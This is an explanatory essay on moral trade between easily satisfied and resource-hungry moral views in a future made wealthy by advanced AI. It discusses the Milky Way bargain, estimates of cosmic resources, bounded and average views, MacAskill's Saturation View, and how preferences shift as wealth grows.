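# Moral trade between easily satisfied and resource-hungry values after advanced AI

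## Satiable views, linear views and the idea of moral trade

People with different moral views can sometimes divide a large stock of resources so that each group gets nearly everything it hoped for. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine a future society in which most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better if it contains more total wellbeing. The common-sense group turns the Milky Way into its idea of a utopia. The utilitarians take all the other galaxies reachable from Earth and fill them with as much wellbeing as they can. Each group then has a future very close to the best possible one by its own standard.

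The division works because the two groups value additional resources differently. People with common-sense values gain little from further galaxies once they have the Milky Way's hundreds of billions of stars. For a total utilitarian, each galaxy counts about as much as the one before, so giving up one in a billion means losing about a billionth of the achievable total. MacAskill's own summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, describes a smaller version of the bargain, in which environmentalists, who mainly want to preserve natural ecosystems, keep the Earth and utilitarians go out to distant galaxies.

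### How value grows with resources

To make the contrast exact, let V(*r*) be the most value, by a given moral view's own standard, that anyone could produce with a quantity *r* of resources (matter and energy), and let V(0) be zero. V measures what resources could produce if used as well as possible, since a galaxy full of stars that nobody uses may be worth nothing to a utilitarian.

On a satiable view, a small, fixed amount of resources is enough to bring V close to its upper limit. On a linear view, also called resource-hungry, doubling the resources roughly doubles the value if they are put to their best use. On a sublinear view, each added unit of resources adds less value than the last, and V may or may not have an upper limit. The table below gives one example formula for a satiable view, two for sublinear views with no upper limit, and one for a linear view, each scaled so that one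 unit of resources yields a value of 1.

| Kind of view (example formula) | 1 unit | 10 units | 1,000 units | Value of 1 unit as a share of the value of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable (1.01*r* / (*r* + 0.01)) | 1 | 1.009 | 1.01 | 99% |
| Sublinear, logarithmic (log₂(1 + *r*)) | 1 | 3.5 | 10 | 10% |
| Sublinear, square root (√*r*) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 3% |
| Linear (*r*) | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

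The last column provides most of the argument for trade. Someone with the satiable view gets 99% of the value of all thousand units from just one. Someone with the linear view gets only 0.1% from one unit, and so loses only 0.1% by giving it away. The two sublinear views fall in between, but not very near the satiable one, so diminishing returns alone do not make a view easy to satisfy.

The satiable formula also has diminishing returns, so strictly speaking it is sublinear too, but its curve flattens earlier. A view can be bounded, meaning that total value can never exceed some fixed amount, without being satiable, because value might come near that limit only after most of the reachable universe has been used.

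Values on all such curves can be compared along a row but not down a column. Nothing here implies that one unit of utilitarian value equals one unit of common-sense value, and no later argument about trade depends on this. Some moral theories also don't assign numbers to outcomes. They may hold that two outcomes are incomparable, or that one is better but not by any definite amount. For such a theory, "99% of the best possible" is at most a loose description.

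A linear view need not be noble, either. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in the Forethought essay that a person could want 2,000 identical blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for their own sake.

### Trade between moral views

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord developed the general idea behind the Milky Way bargain using more everyday cases. In the first, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Her friend Paul gives 10% of his income to organisations that help people in poor countries. He doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat mostly because it is convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will raise her donations to fight poverty from about $100 a year to 1% of her income. Either can end the arrangement at any time.

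Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in exchange for a small inconvenience. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, and neither has had to change the other's mind.

A moral trade is an exchange after which each party thinks, by its own moral view, that the world is better or its duties are better met. Ord's formal definition is somewhat wider, covering any trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. It includes the case where Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat and the stranger gains only money. Ord uses "pure" moral trade for exchanges that both sides judge morally better. His definition excludes trades between people who disagree morally if the disagreement isn't what makes the trade possible. For example, if one charity swaps a car for another charity's help with its website, the directors may have quite different ethics,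 but the swap happens because the charities have different needs.

His second case shows that people can trade even on an issue where they oppose each other. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a group fighting a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a group supporting it. An onlooker remarks that the two gifts cancel out. Both like Oxfam, so they send their money there instead. The gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000 to Oxfam, and he could still give $9,000 to his cause. They also don't have to agree on which side uses money better. Suppose each thinks their own side uses it twice as well. Then each values $1,000 to each side the same as $500 to their own side alone, and the alternative is $2,000 to Oxfam. Both should take the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter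 as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

In economics, the no-deal outcome is what each party gets without an agreement, which for Rebecca and Christopher means $1,000 on each side of the gun bill. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off by its own values and none worse off. Ord plots every available option on a graph, with the vertical axis showing its worth on one party's view and the horizontal axis its worth on the other's. Options above and to the right of the no-deal outcome are better on both views, and those are the ones that two free people could agree on.

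An option can be Pareto optimal and still fail this test. Suppose the utilitarians took every galaxy, including the Milky Way. Any change that helped the common-sense group would then make the utilitarians worse off, so the outcome would be Pareto optimal. The common-sense group would still refuse it, because they would do better with no deal.

Sometimes no available option is better by both parties' values than acting separately. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects. They would achieve more together, but each would slightly rather work alone on their own project than join the other's. If the occasion repeats, they could alternate. They could also toss a coin, possibly a weighted one, and both work on the winner's project. Or one could join the other's project in return for a side payment, such as a shift in the other's charitable giving. Side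 payments work best in something that can be finely divided, such as a stock of billions of galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's Milky Way example describes an attractive division of the galaxies but doesn't specify what would happen without a deal. Whether the groups would trade to reach that division depends on the no-deal outcome. If the common-sense majority would otherwise keep everything, its members already have nearly all the value they can get. They could hand over the other galaxies at almost no loss, but they would have little reason to do so unless the utilitarians found something to offer them. If the two groups would otherwise fight, or gamble on a vote that hands the winner everything, both have a lot to gain from the same division.

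Moral trade is rare today. Senators trade votes on bills. In the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites such as Nader Trader matched voters in safe states with voters in swing states, so that each could cast the other's preferred vote where it would do more good. Several of these sites closed for fear of prosecution, though a federal appeals court later held the practice legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge proposed to do for party donations what Rebecca and Christopher did for guns, but it went offline before matching any. Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, including trust that Paul was not about to give up meat anyway.

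### Why advanced AI raises the question

Ord's cases concern diets, donations and votes, but others had already approached the subject by considering the far future. Brian Tomasik argued in the essay *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) that groups with different values who compete for power can each expect more from an agreed compromise than from a winner-takes-all contest. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) came close to the Milky Way example. He considered a superintelligent machine that would turn the accessible universe into whatever produces the most pleasure, and observed that people could set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for their own needs while reducing the total very little. Bostrom presented the preserve as a concession, though, and not as part of a bargain with a second party. Moorhouse and MacAskill combined the idea of a bargain with the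 idea of a preserve.

They have several reasons for tying the matter to AI, the most obvious being wealth. If machines automate the economy, they write in the Forethought essay, the people who decide society's direction could be millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. Today, people with very different moral views agree on much of what to do next, because health, wealth and freedom help with almost any goal. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure makes a life go well, and someone who thinks satisfied preferences do, would both pay to cure a disease. With enormous wealth and technology, they would run out of such shared projects. The hedonist might then want to build minds in a state of undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, which the other would find close to worthless. They would then face the question of how to divide resources between them, which scarcity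 now mostly hides.

Space settlement makes the quantities so lopsided. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates the energy needed to send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. The plan is to take apart the planet Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, then use their power to launch the probes, each carrying a 30-gram, AI-run machine that would copy itself on arrival. The most energy-intensive version, which uses fusion rockets for braking, needs about six hours of the Sun's output. That figure rests on some generous engineering assumptions and depends heavily on the payload. With a 500-tonne self-copying machine of the kind an engineer sketched in 1980, the same launch would take 11,400 years of sunlight, though that is still a short time by the standards of galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg also acknowledge that showing a design to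 be compatible with known physics is much easier than showing that anyone could build it.

The third reason is that early decisions may last. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about "early lock-in", in which the people making the most important choices close off the best futures for everyone who comes later. Physics gives some support for this worry at the largest scale. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) finds that because the expansion of space is accelerating, a traveller who goes more than half the distance we could ever reach can never come back or even send a signal home. Only about 2 billion of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies lie within that distance, so nobody near Earth could ever find out what settlers had done with most of the galaxies in the utilitarians' share.

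However, people could take a very long time to agree on the terms of a division without losing much of what they were dividing. By Ord's figures, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies. If decisions come early, the reasons will be political and technological rather than physical.

### How much there is to divide

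The accessible resources are the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. Under the standard model of cosmology, nothing leaving now, not even light, could reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that 17.5 billion galaxies lie within this distance and rounds this up to about 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty.

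The Milky Way's share depends on what one counts and on how fast the ships go.

| Estimate | Reachable total | Milky Way's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, galaxies, at light speed | 20 billion galaxies | 1 in 20 billion |
| Ord, starlight, at light speed | a billion times the Milky Way's | 1 in 1 billion |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, galaxies, launched at 99% of light speed | 4.13 billion galaxies | 1 in 4 billion |
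| Armstrong and Sandberg, galaxies, launched at 80% | 762 million galaxies | 1 in 760 million |
| Armstrong and Sandberg, galaxies, launched at 50% | 116 million galaxies | 1 in 116 million |

The first two rows differ because the Milky Way is large and much brighter than the average galaxy counted. Speed matters because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance. By Ord's rule, ships held to 10% of light speed would reach only a thousandth as much matter as ships at nearly light speed, which would make the Milky Way about a millionth of the total starlight. The figures from Armstrong and Sandberg fall off faster than the cube rule implies because their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies.

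One billionth is a fair round figure for the Milky Way's share. It matches the starlight measure, which tracks usable resources better than a count of galaxies, and it falls within the range of the other measures. At that figure, a linear view loses about as much by leaving the Milky Way to the common-sense group as it would by setting out five years late.

The argument would hardly change if the figure were wrong by a factor of a thousand, since a millionth is still tiny. Some of the doubts affect the total more than the share. Ord notes that dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of all matter, and nobody knows how to use either. Aliens may also have already settled some of the distant galaxies. The cosmology is a deeper worry. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) relies on the same standard model, and its author, like Ord, warns that a change in the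 physics could alter the picture dramatically. For instance, if the universe's expansion is not accelerating, the limit of 16.5 billion light years would not hold.

The example works least well if nobody ever leaves the Milky Way. Escaping the galaxy from Earth's position takes about 0.2% of light speed, and a civilisation that never managed it might have only this galaxy to share. The common-sense group could not then have all of it and leave anything for the utilitarians. But the group might not need the whole galaxy, which has about 250 billion stars. An environmentalist content with the Earth would give up nearly all of them.

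## Which moral theories can be satisfied with few resources

The environmentalist who is content with the Earth needs a definite amount of resources, but few moral theories specify how much would satisfy them. We can work this out by asking how much value a second galaxy would add, according to the theory, once one galaxy has been put to its best use. The table sorts the main families of theory by the answer, which in most rows depends on a detail that the theory's name leaves open.

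| Moral theory | What counts | A small share is enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Total, critical-level and prioritarian views | The sum of a term for each individual's welfare | Never, as long as more resources can support more good lives |
| Average and variable-value views | Average welfare, sometimes with limited weight on numbers | Few lives exist outside the civilisation's control |
| Other views with a ceiling on value | Total value, up to the ceiling | The ceiling is low and applies only to what humanity adds |
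| Person-affecting views | How well particular people fare | One person's welfare levels off |
| Sufficiency views | Whether everyone has enough | People who have enough add nothing by existing |
| Rights-based views | Whether anyone suffers a wrong | Nobody has a right to a fixed fraction of everything |
| Views centred on Earth, a community or nature | One place or group | The same good elsewhere adds little |
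| The Saturation View | Each kind of experience, up to a ceiling | There are few kinds and each fills up quickly |

### Adding up lives

Total utilitarianism is the simplest linear view. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, include it in a family of "additive" theories, on which the value of a population is the sum of *f*(*w*) over all individuals, where *w* is an individual's welfare. For a total utilitarian, *f*(*w*) = *w*. On critical-level utilitarianism, *f*(*w*) = *w* − *c*, so a new life makes the world better only if its welfare exceeds a fixed level *c*. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, so their *f* rises more and more slowly as welfare increases.

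Prioritarianism is as resource-hungry as utilitarianism. It has diminishing returns within one life, but people who settle a new galaxy can create new people there, and each new life starts at the level where gains in welfare count most. If one galaxy holds *N* people who each contribute 5 units of value, two galaxies give 10*N*.

By the same test, some sufficiency views, on which the moral aim is that everyone should have enough, are satiable and others are linear. Tarsney and Thomas treat sufficiency views as a special case of prioritarianism. Suppose *f* rises steeply until a person has enough and hardly at all after that. If a person with just enough still adds something positive, a trillion more such people add a trillion times as much, and the view is linear. But if *f* is zero for anyone with enough and negative for anyone below that, the highest possible total is zero. A society reaches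 it as soon as everyone has enough, so this version is satiable.

Total utilitarians might also get diminishing returns from resources if they think physics could allow someone to create infinite value. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a total utilitarian who spends resources on raising the probability of creating it. She would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would raise the probability by less. Returns would also diminish if she sought bargains with distant civilisations she could never contact, where each side acts on a guess about what the other would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave these ideas for later work, and they doubt that the returns would diminish by much. If infinite value is possible, she may want as much of it as she can get.

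### Averages and the lives nobody can change

According to average utilitarianism, the value of a population is its average welfare. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people with a welfare of 1 each. One option raises them all to 2. The other leaves them at 1 and adds *n* new people with a welfare of 1.5. A total utilitarian prefers adding the new people if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. An average utilitarian always prefers the first option, because the average stays below 1.5 however many people are added.

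This suggests that a small population of superb lives would satisfy an average utilitarian. However, past people and animals count in the average too. Suppose that *Z* lives with an average welfare of *c* exist whatever anyone does, and that a civilisation adds *n* lives with a welfare of *w*. The average then rises by

(*w* − *c*) × *n* / (*n* + *Z*).

When *n* equals *Z*, the civilisation has achieved half of the possible rise, and the curve flattens only when *n* is many times larger.

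So the result depends on *Z*. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, and the settlers of one galaxy could easily outnumber them. Animals are harder to outnumber. If ten quintillion (10¹⁹) animals had come into existence every year for half a billion years, *Z* would be 5 × 10²⁷. Tarsney and Thomas quote Nick Bostrom's estimate that a civilisation spread across the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. The Milky Way could support a billionth of that, or 10²³ lives, which would achieve about 0.002% of the possible rise in average welfare. An average utilitarian who counted every insect as one individual would therefore want far more than our galaxy, though a thousandth of the accessible resources would achieve 95% of the possible rise. Bostrom's estimate for simulated lives is 10⁵², in which case the Milky Way alone would be plenty.

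Variable-value views lie between the total view and the average view. On the simplest version, the value of a population is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its size, and that function rises ever more slowly towards a limit. Adding good lives therefore matters a great deal when there are few people and very little when there are many.

In the published version of *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), Tarsney and Thomas prove that average and variable-value views come to agree with critical-level utilitarianism as the unaffected population grows, with the critical level set at that population's average welfare. For the average view, this is because when the unaffected population *Z* is vastly larger than the affected population *n*, *n* / (*n* + *Z*) is almost exactly *n* / *Z*, which doubles when *n* doubles. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real unaffected population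 is at least much larger than the present human one, which is enough to affect many choices that people face today. For a choice about billions of galaxies, the past life of one planet may be far too small for the result to apply, and *Z* would have to include a great many aliens.

### A ceiling on the universe or on humanity's part

Moorhouse and MacAskill make aliens central to their argument about bounded views in *No Easy Eutopia*. According to leading cosmological theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite. A great many other civilisations probably exist. If value has a ceiling that applies to the universe as a whole, humanity's entire future covers only a tiny part of the value curve, and if the curve is smooth, that part is nearly straight.

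Suppose the overall value of a universe containing *T* units of good things is

*v* = 1 − e^(−*T*/*K*),

which can never exceed 1. The constant *K* sets how quickly *v* approaches that ceiling. Let *K* be 1,000, let the rest of the universe contain 1,000 units, and let humanity add at most 1 unit, in proportion to the resources it uses. Without humanity, *v* is 0.632. If humanity uses all the accessible resources, *v* rises by 0.0003677, and if it uses half of them, *v* rises by 0.0001839. Half the resources give 50.01% of the gain. Someone with this view believes in a ceiling on value and would still bargain like a total utilitarian.

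Applying the same formula to humanity's contribution alone changes nothing if *K* stays at 1,000, since half the resources still give 50.01% of the gain. The ceiling also has to be low enough for humanity to get close to it. The table shows the share of the maximum gain at different levels of resource use.

| Resources used | Ceiling on the universe, *K* = 1,000 | Ceiling on humanity's part, *K* = 0.01 | Ceiling on humanity's part, *K* = 10⁻¹⁰ |
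|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth (the Milky Way) | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% | 99.995% |
| 1% | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Half | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Only the last column describes the common-sense group in the Milky Way bargain. Someone in the middle column is also satiable, but would need about a twentieth of all resources, or 50 million times the Milky Way's share, to feel that little was missing.

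The size of the background matters less in this example than it seems to. With this formula, a larger background shrinks every gain by the same factor, so the percentages stay the same. The first column rises in a straight line because *K* is a thousand times larger than anything humanity can add. Someone could therefore combine the exponential curve with a low ceiling on the whole universe and remain satiable, but she would have to believe that the universe was already so close to its ceiling that nothing humanity did could matter much. On other curves, such as *T* / (*T* + *K*), a large background makes the part of the curve that humanity can affect nearly straight even when *K* is small.

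Views that put the ceiling on humanity's contribution can favor a plan that seems worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose the rest of the universe contains either 0 units of value or 1, with equal chances. Plan A adds 1 unit in both cases, so the universe ends up with 1 or 2. Plan B adds 2.1 units if the rest contains 0 and nothing if it contains 1, so the universe ends up with 2.1 or 1. Plan B looks better because it keeps the same chance of 1 and raises the other outcome from 2 to 2.1. But on the curve 1 − e^(−*h*), where *h* is what humanity adds, Plan A scores 0.63 and Plan B averages 0.44. Moorhouse and MacAskill count this violation of stochastic dominance as a major mark against such views.

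They also ask how a ceiling on value should apply to bad things. Suppose 1 − e^(−*x*/2) measures both the value of *x* units of good and the disvalue of *x* units of bad. One future has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, and another has 5 units of good and no bad. Applying the curve to goods and bads separately and then subtracting gives the first future 0.60 and the second 0.92, so the second is better. Subtracting first and then applying the curve gives them 0.99 and 0.92, so the first is better.

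For people who value goods and bads separately, a low ceiling makes even a small amount of bad matter a great deal. Suppose a pleasant utopia around one star reaches at least half the ceiling, and equal amounts of good and bad have equal weight. The accessible universe has about 10²² stars, so if one part in 10²² of its resources goes to bad things, that one star system's worth of bad cancels at least half of the best possible value. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this but leads to odd judgements elsewhere. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be worth nothing, and adding one pleasant solar system would make the whole future mostly great.

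Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make a near-best future easy to reach. But a view that makes such a future hard to reach may still take few resources to satisfy in a trade. For example, someone who thinks the value of good things has a low upper limit, and who strongly objects to bad things, needs hardly any resources. She does need other people to avoid doing what she considers bad, but views that condemn what others do are a separate matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask which views are plausible, whereas a trade depends on the views people actually hold, which may be implausible.

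### Particular people, rights and places

Many people whose values can be satisfied with few resources would never describe those values with a formula, because they care about particular people or things. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. On the usual version of this view, creating a happy person is neither good nor bad, so the fact that trillions of people could live in distant galaxies is no reason to settle those galaxies.

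A person-affecting view lacks the main source of linear value, but that alone doesn't make it satiable. About 8 billion people are alive and about 20 billion galaxies are reachable, or two and a half galaxies per person. If a person could use a galaxy to live for trillions of years, or to have experiences far better than any so far, and her welfare kept growing in proportion to the resources she used, the view would be as resource-hungry as utilitarianism. It is satiable only if, past some point, more resources do little to improve a single life.

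Rights-based views often have no value curve relating resources to how good an outcome is. Someone who thinks morality consists of not killing, deceiving or coercing people may have no opinion about how good a galaxy full of happy people would be. In his introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill suspects that any plausible theory of this kind will include some substitute for "good", since its supporters will want to say that a trillion tortured people are worse than a billion slightly unhappy ones. Respecting rights takes little matter and energy, except for a right to an equal share of resources that nobody yet owns. Someone who takes that right seriously will demand her fraction of the total, however large it is.

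In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse describes a "scope-insensitive" person who will think the future is great as long as her own "neck of the woods" is how she wants it and the rest contains nothing she finds morally repugnant. This description fits people whose main concern is a family, a nation, a religious community or the Earth. He thinks this kind of position is less secure than it first appears, but not hopeless.

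People who care about nature can differ greatly in how they want resources used. Someone who wants to preserve the Earth's existing species and ecosystems is satisfied with one planet. Someone who thinks living ecosystems are good wherever they are will want to plant them around other stars, and could plant twice as many with twice as many stars. A third person might think that untouched places, including lifeless ones, should stay untouched. She would need no resources for herself but would object to almost every plan for using them.

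### Separability

Supporters of linear views have a strong argument that starts from a property called separability, although these views might seem unusual because hardly anyone wants a billionth galaxy. On a separable view, when we compare our options, we can ignore any group of people who will exist whatever we choose. Tarsney and Thomas express this as the rule that *X* together with *Z* is better than *Y* together with *Z* exactly when *X* is better than *Y*.

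It seems that whether to found a new settlement should not depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many aliens live in galaxies that nobody here will ever see. On a view that puts a ceiling on the value of the universe, the decision does depend on such facts. In the example above, humanity's future adds e^(−10), or about one 22,000th, as much value if the rest of the universe contains 10,000 units as it does if the rest is empty. Moorhouse and MacAskill state that, at large enough scales, only linear views are separable in resources, meaning that each region contributes its value independently of the others.

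If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, aliens no longer affect the calculation, but the same difficulty arises within humanity's territory. Someone who is nearly satisfied by a flourishing Milky Way must think that flourishing lives in the Andromeda galaxy matter less because the Milky Way is flourishing, and the people in Andromeda might reasonably ask for a justification.

One reply is that some ordinary values require comparisons with what exists elsewhere. If it is better for the world to contain many different kinds of good life, the value of adding one more depends on which kinds already exist. Another reply is that separability has implications that are hard to accept. MacAskill's *The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026) cites a result by the economists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson: given some standard technical assumptions, the only separable views of population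 are critical-level views, which include total utilitarianism as the special case where the level is zero. Total utilitarianism leads to what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. A positive critical level avoids this, but it implies that adding lives barely worth living makes the world worse. Someone who can't accept either result has to give up separability.

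### Fanaticism

Critics of linear views call them fanatical because they rank a tiny chance of something enormous above a certain and very good outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed utopia confined to our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Our solar system has one of about 10²² accessible stars, so on a linear view the gamble is about 10¹⁷ times as valuable as the guarantee.

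A linear view is a claim about which outcomes are better, and someone can hold it while also accepting a rule against reckless gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this is consistent, but they still find something wrong with rating the gamble so highly.

Defenders can also argue that the alternative is arbitrary. MacAskill's draft sets out an argument that starts from a guaranteed good outcome. Exchanging it for a 99.9% chance of ten times as much welfare, and otherwise nothing, looks like an improvement, and so does each further exchange on the same terms. After 50,000 exchanges, there is a chance of about 2 in 10²² of getting 10^50,000 times the original welfare. Anyone who rejects this last gamble has to say which exchange was the mistake, when each looked as good as the one before.

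The accessible universe is too small for that sequence to continue to its end. Growing from one star to 10²² takes only 22 tenfold steps, and after 22 exchanges the chance of success is still 98%. A person with linear values who accepted every exchange would therefore take a risk that many people would find reasonable. The 0.001% gamble is still a problem, because the certain alternative is so small that almost any chance outweighs it.

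Bounded views give implausible results about suffering if they put a floor on disvalue as well as a ceiling on value. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the universe is otherwise empty and that it already contains an enormous amount of suffering. She can do nothing, or take an option that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the universe with suffering is already near the floor, a trillion more lives of suffering add almost no disvalue, so on these views she should take the option. MacAskill sees no way to avoid both this result and fanaticism without abandoning expected value maximisation.

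### A ceiling for each kind of experience

MacAskill's own proposal is the Saturation View, which he developed with Christian Tarsney and published as a draft in April 2026. It responds to what he calls the monoculture problem. Total utilitarianism implies that, with fixed resources and the ability to copy digital minds, the best use of a galaxy is to repeat whichever life produces the most welfare per unit of resources as often as physics allows. MacAskill thinks a future of varied excellent lives would be better, even if the average life in it were slightly less good.

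The Saturation View places every possible kind of experience in a landscape, with similar kinds close together. An experience adds "intensity" to its own place and to nearby places, in proportion to its welfare. A concave function with an upper limit then converts the intensity at each place into value, so further near-copies of an experience add less and less. The total value is the sum over the landscape for good experiences, minus the same sum for bad ones.

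The draft includes a toy version with nine kinds arranged in a three-by-three grid. The eight outer cells are kinds with high welfare, and each spreads its intensity equally over its own cell and the cells that touch it. A cell with intensity *x* is worth *x* / (*x* + 1), which is always less than 1. If a civilisation produces 60 units of welfare, all of one kind from the middle of an edge, six cells receive 10 units each and the world is worth 5.5. If it divides the 60 units equally among the eight outer kinds, the world is worth 7.7. With 120 units, the two worlds are worth 5.7 and 8.3. As welfare increases further, the value of the single-kind world approaches 6 and that of the varied world approaches 9.

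In the toy version, a civilisation gets most of the available value early. The full view takes more resources to satisfy, for two reasons. MacAskill suggests that each experience reaches only a minute part of the landscape, because coming close to the maximum should take "trillions of trillions" of different forms of life or experience. He also suggests that value rises almost linearly until the number of near-copies becomes huge. He mentions, for example, a kind that would need trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to its limit.

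Together, those illustrative figures mean that getting halfway takes at least 10²⁴ kinds of experience with 10³⁶ copies each, or 10⁶⁰ experiences. Bostrom's 10⁵² simulated lives of a century each would contain about 3 × 10⁶¹ one-second experiences, so getting halfway would use about 3% of all accessible resources, tens of millions of times the Milky Way's share. If the basic unit were a whole life, as MacAskill allows but doesn't favour, even all the accessible resources would fall short of halfway by a factor of 100 million, and the view would in practice be linear. Nobody knows the true numbers, and different ones could make the view easy to satisfy, but someone who accepts MacAskill's suggestions has no reason to be content with one galaxy.

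In a follow-up post, *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, MacAskill adds a reason that concerns what the future contains more than its size. A future full of joyful and very diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all of them were recognisably human, because it would leave out whatever good lives AI systems or alien-like minds could have. A supporter of the view would want many kinds of experience that might not interest a common-sense utopian.

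Elliott Thornley's objection to this view is that moving from the uniform world to the varied one requires making a particular person's life worse while making nobody's better. MacAskill replied that the claim concerns the pattern of value in the world, and that most people choosing a very long life for themselves would prefer many wonderful experiences to one repeated forever. A later forum post, *The Reified Referent*, takes Thornley's objection further by arguing that nobody may ever experience the pattern, in which case valuing it for its own sake amounts to inventing someone who does. MacAskill's analogy to a single life is therefore weaker than it looks, because a person who lives a varied life can remember it.

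Other critics doubt the theory's structure. MacAskill avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by assuming that barely good experiences can fill only a limited part of the landscape. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The Saturation View* called this ad hoc, since barely good lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects more broadly that MacAskill fitted the theory to his and his collaborators' moral intuitions rather than to independent facts. MacAskill openly treats the landscape and its distances as devices for producing plausible judgements, and thinks that agreement with considered judgements can justify them. This method is common in ethics, but it does little to settle how many kinds of experience there are, which determines how much a supporter of the theory would want.

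The Saturation View also violates separability, though MacAskill argues that it does so only mildly, because the lives of ancient Egyptians or distant aliens affect the value of new lives only where the experiences are very similar. Another commenter on the forum post replied that the problem returns once numbers are large enough, and that MacAskill's objections to total utilitarianism concern exactly such large numbers. A deep and happy life could add almost no value because similar lives exist too far away for anyone to know about them. Likewise, more torture could add almost no disvalue if enough similar torture already exists. MacAskill regards this "cheap suffering" as the strongest argument against the view.

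A reader of MacAskill's follow-up post argued that if the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience already exists infinitely many times. On the simplest version of the view, nothing anyone does could then add value, so its supporters would need no resources at all. MacAskill had anticipated this problem in his draft, and leans towards using numbers that distinguish between sizes of infinity, so that one more good life still makes an infinitely small improvement.

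## How people's preferences may change as they become very rich

Someone who thinks a flourishing Milky Way is nearly as good as the world could get will usually want other things too, such as a comfortable home, a long life, or the success of her country. What she asks for in a bargain depends on all her wants. If the value she gets from even one of them keeps rising in proportion to resources, she may turn down an arrangement that would fully satisfy her moral view. She may hardly notice such a want today but would notice it if she became a billion times richer, so it is uncertain whether easily satisfied parties would still exist when the galaxies were divided up.

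### The slowest-diminishing want

A person with several wants and a limited budget does best by spending each dollar where it adds the most value. Food and housing come first, because a little spending on them adds a great deal. As she spends more on them, each extra dollar adds less, and eventually she does better to spend it on something where the value of each extra dollar falls more slowly.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), an article about goods that many people value for moral reasons whoever pays for them, illustrates this with a formula. Leaving out its term for the shared goods, a person's satisfaction is

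√*x* + 0.025*y*,

where *x* is the number of dollars she spends on comforts and *y* is the number she spends on something she values linearly, such as simulated copies of herself. An extra dollar on comforts adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls as *x* grows. An extra dollar on the linear want always adds 0.025. The two are equal when √*x* = 20, so when *x* = 400. She spends her first $400 on comforts and every dollar after that on copies.

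With $10,000, she gets 20 units of satisfaction from comforts and 240 from copies. A deal that protected her comforts and took everything else would remove 92% of her satisfaction, so she is not a satiable party, even though her desire for comforts is easy to satisfy.

Giving the linear want less weight raises the threshold at which preferences change but does not remove it. If the weight is a thousand times smaller, the threshold is a million times higher, at $400 million.

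| Budget | Share spent on comforts, linear weight 0.025 | Share spent on comforts, linear weight 0.000025 |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 100% | 100% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 100% |
| $1 billion | 0.00004% | 40% |
| $10 billion | 0.000004% | 4% |
| $1 trillion | almost 0% | 0.04% |

The second person looks entirely satiable at $10,000, but at $10 billion she spends 96% of her money on the linear want. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same reasoning in their Forethought essay to argue that people with even a weak preference for promoting the good would devote almost everything to it if they became rich enough.

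One want can come to take almost all of a person's spending even if its returns also diminish, as long as they diminish more slowly than those of other wants. Suppose satisfaction is ln(*x*) + √*y*, where *x* and *y* are the dollars spent on two wants. Returns diminish for both, but faster for the first. A person with $10,000 does best by spending about $198, or 2%, on the first want. With $1 trillion, the best amount is about $2 million, or 0.0002%. As wealth grows, spending on the first want keeps rising, but its share of the total approaches zero.

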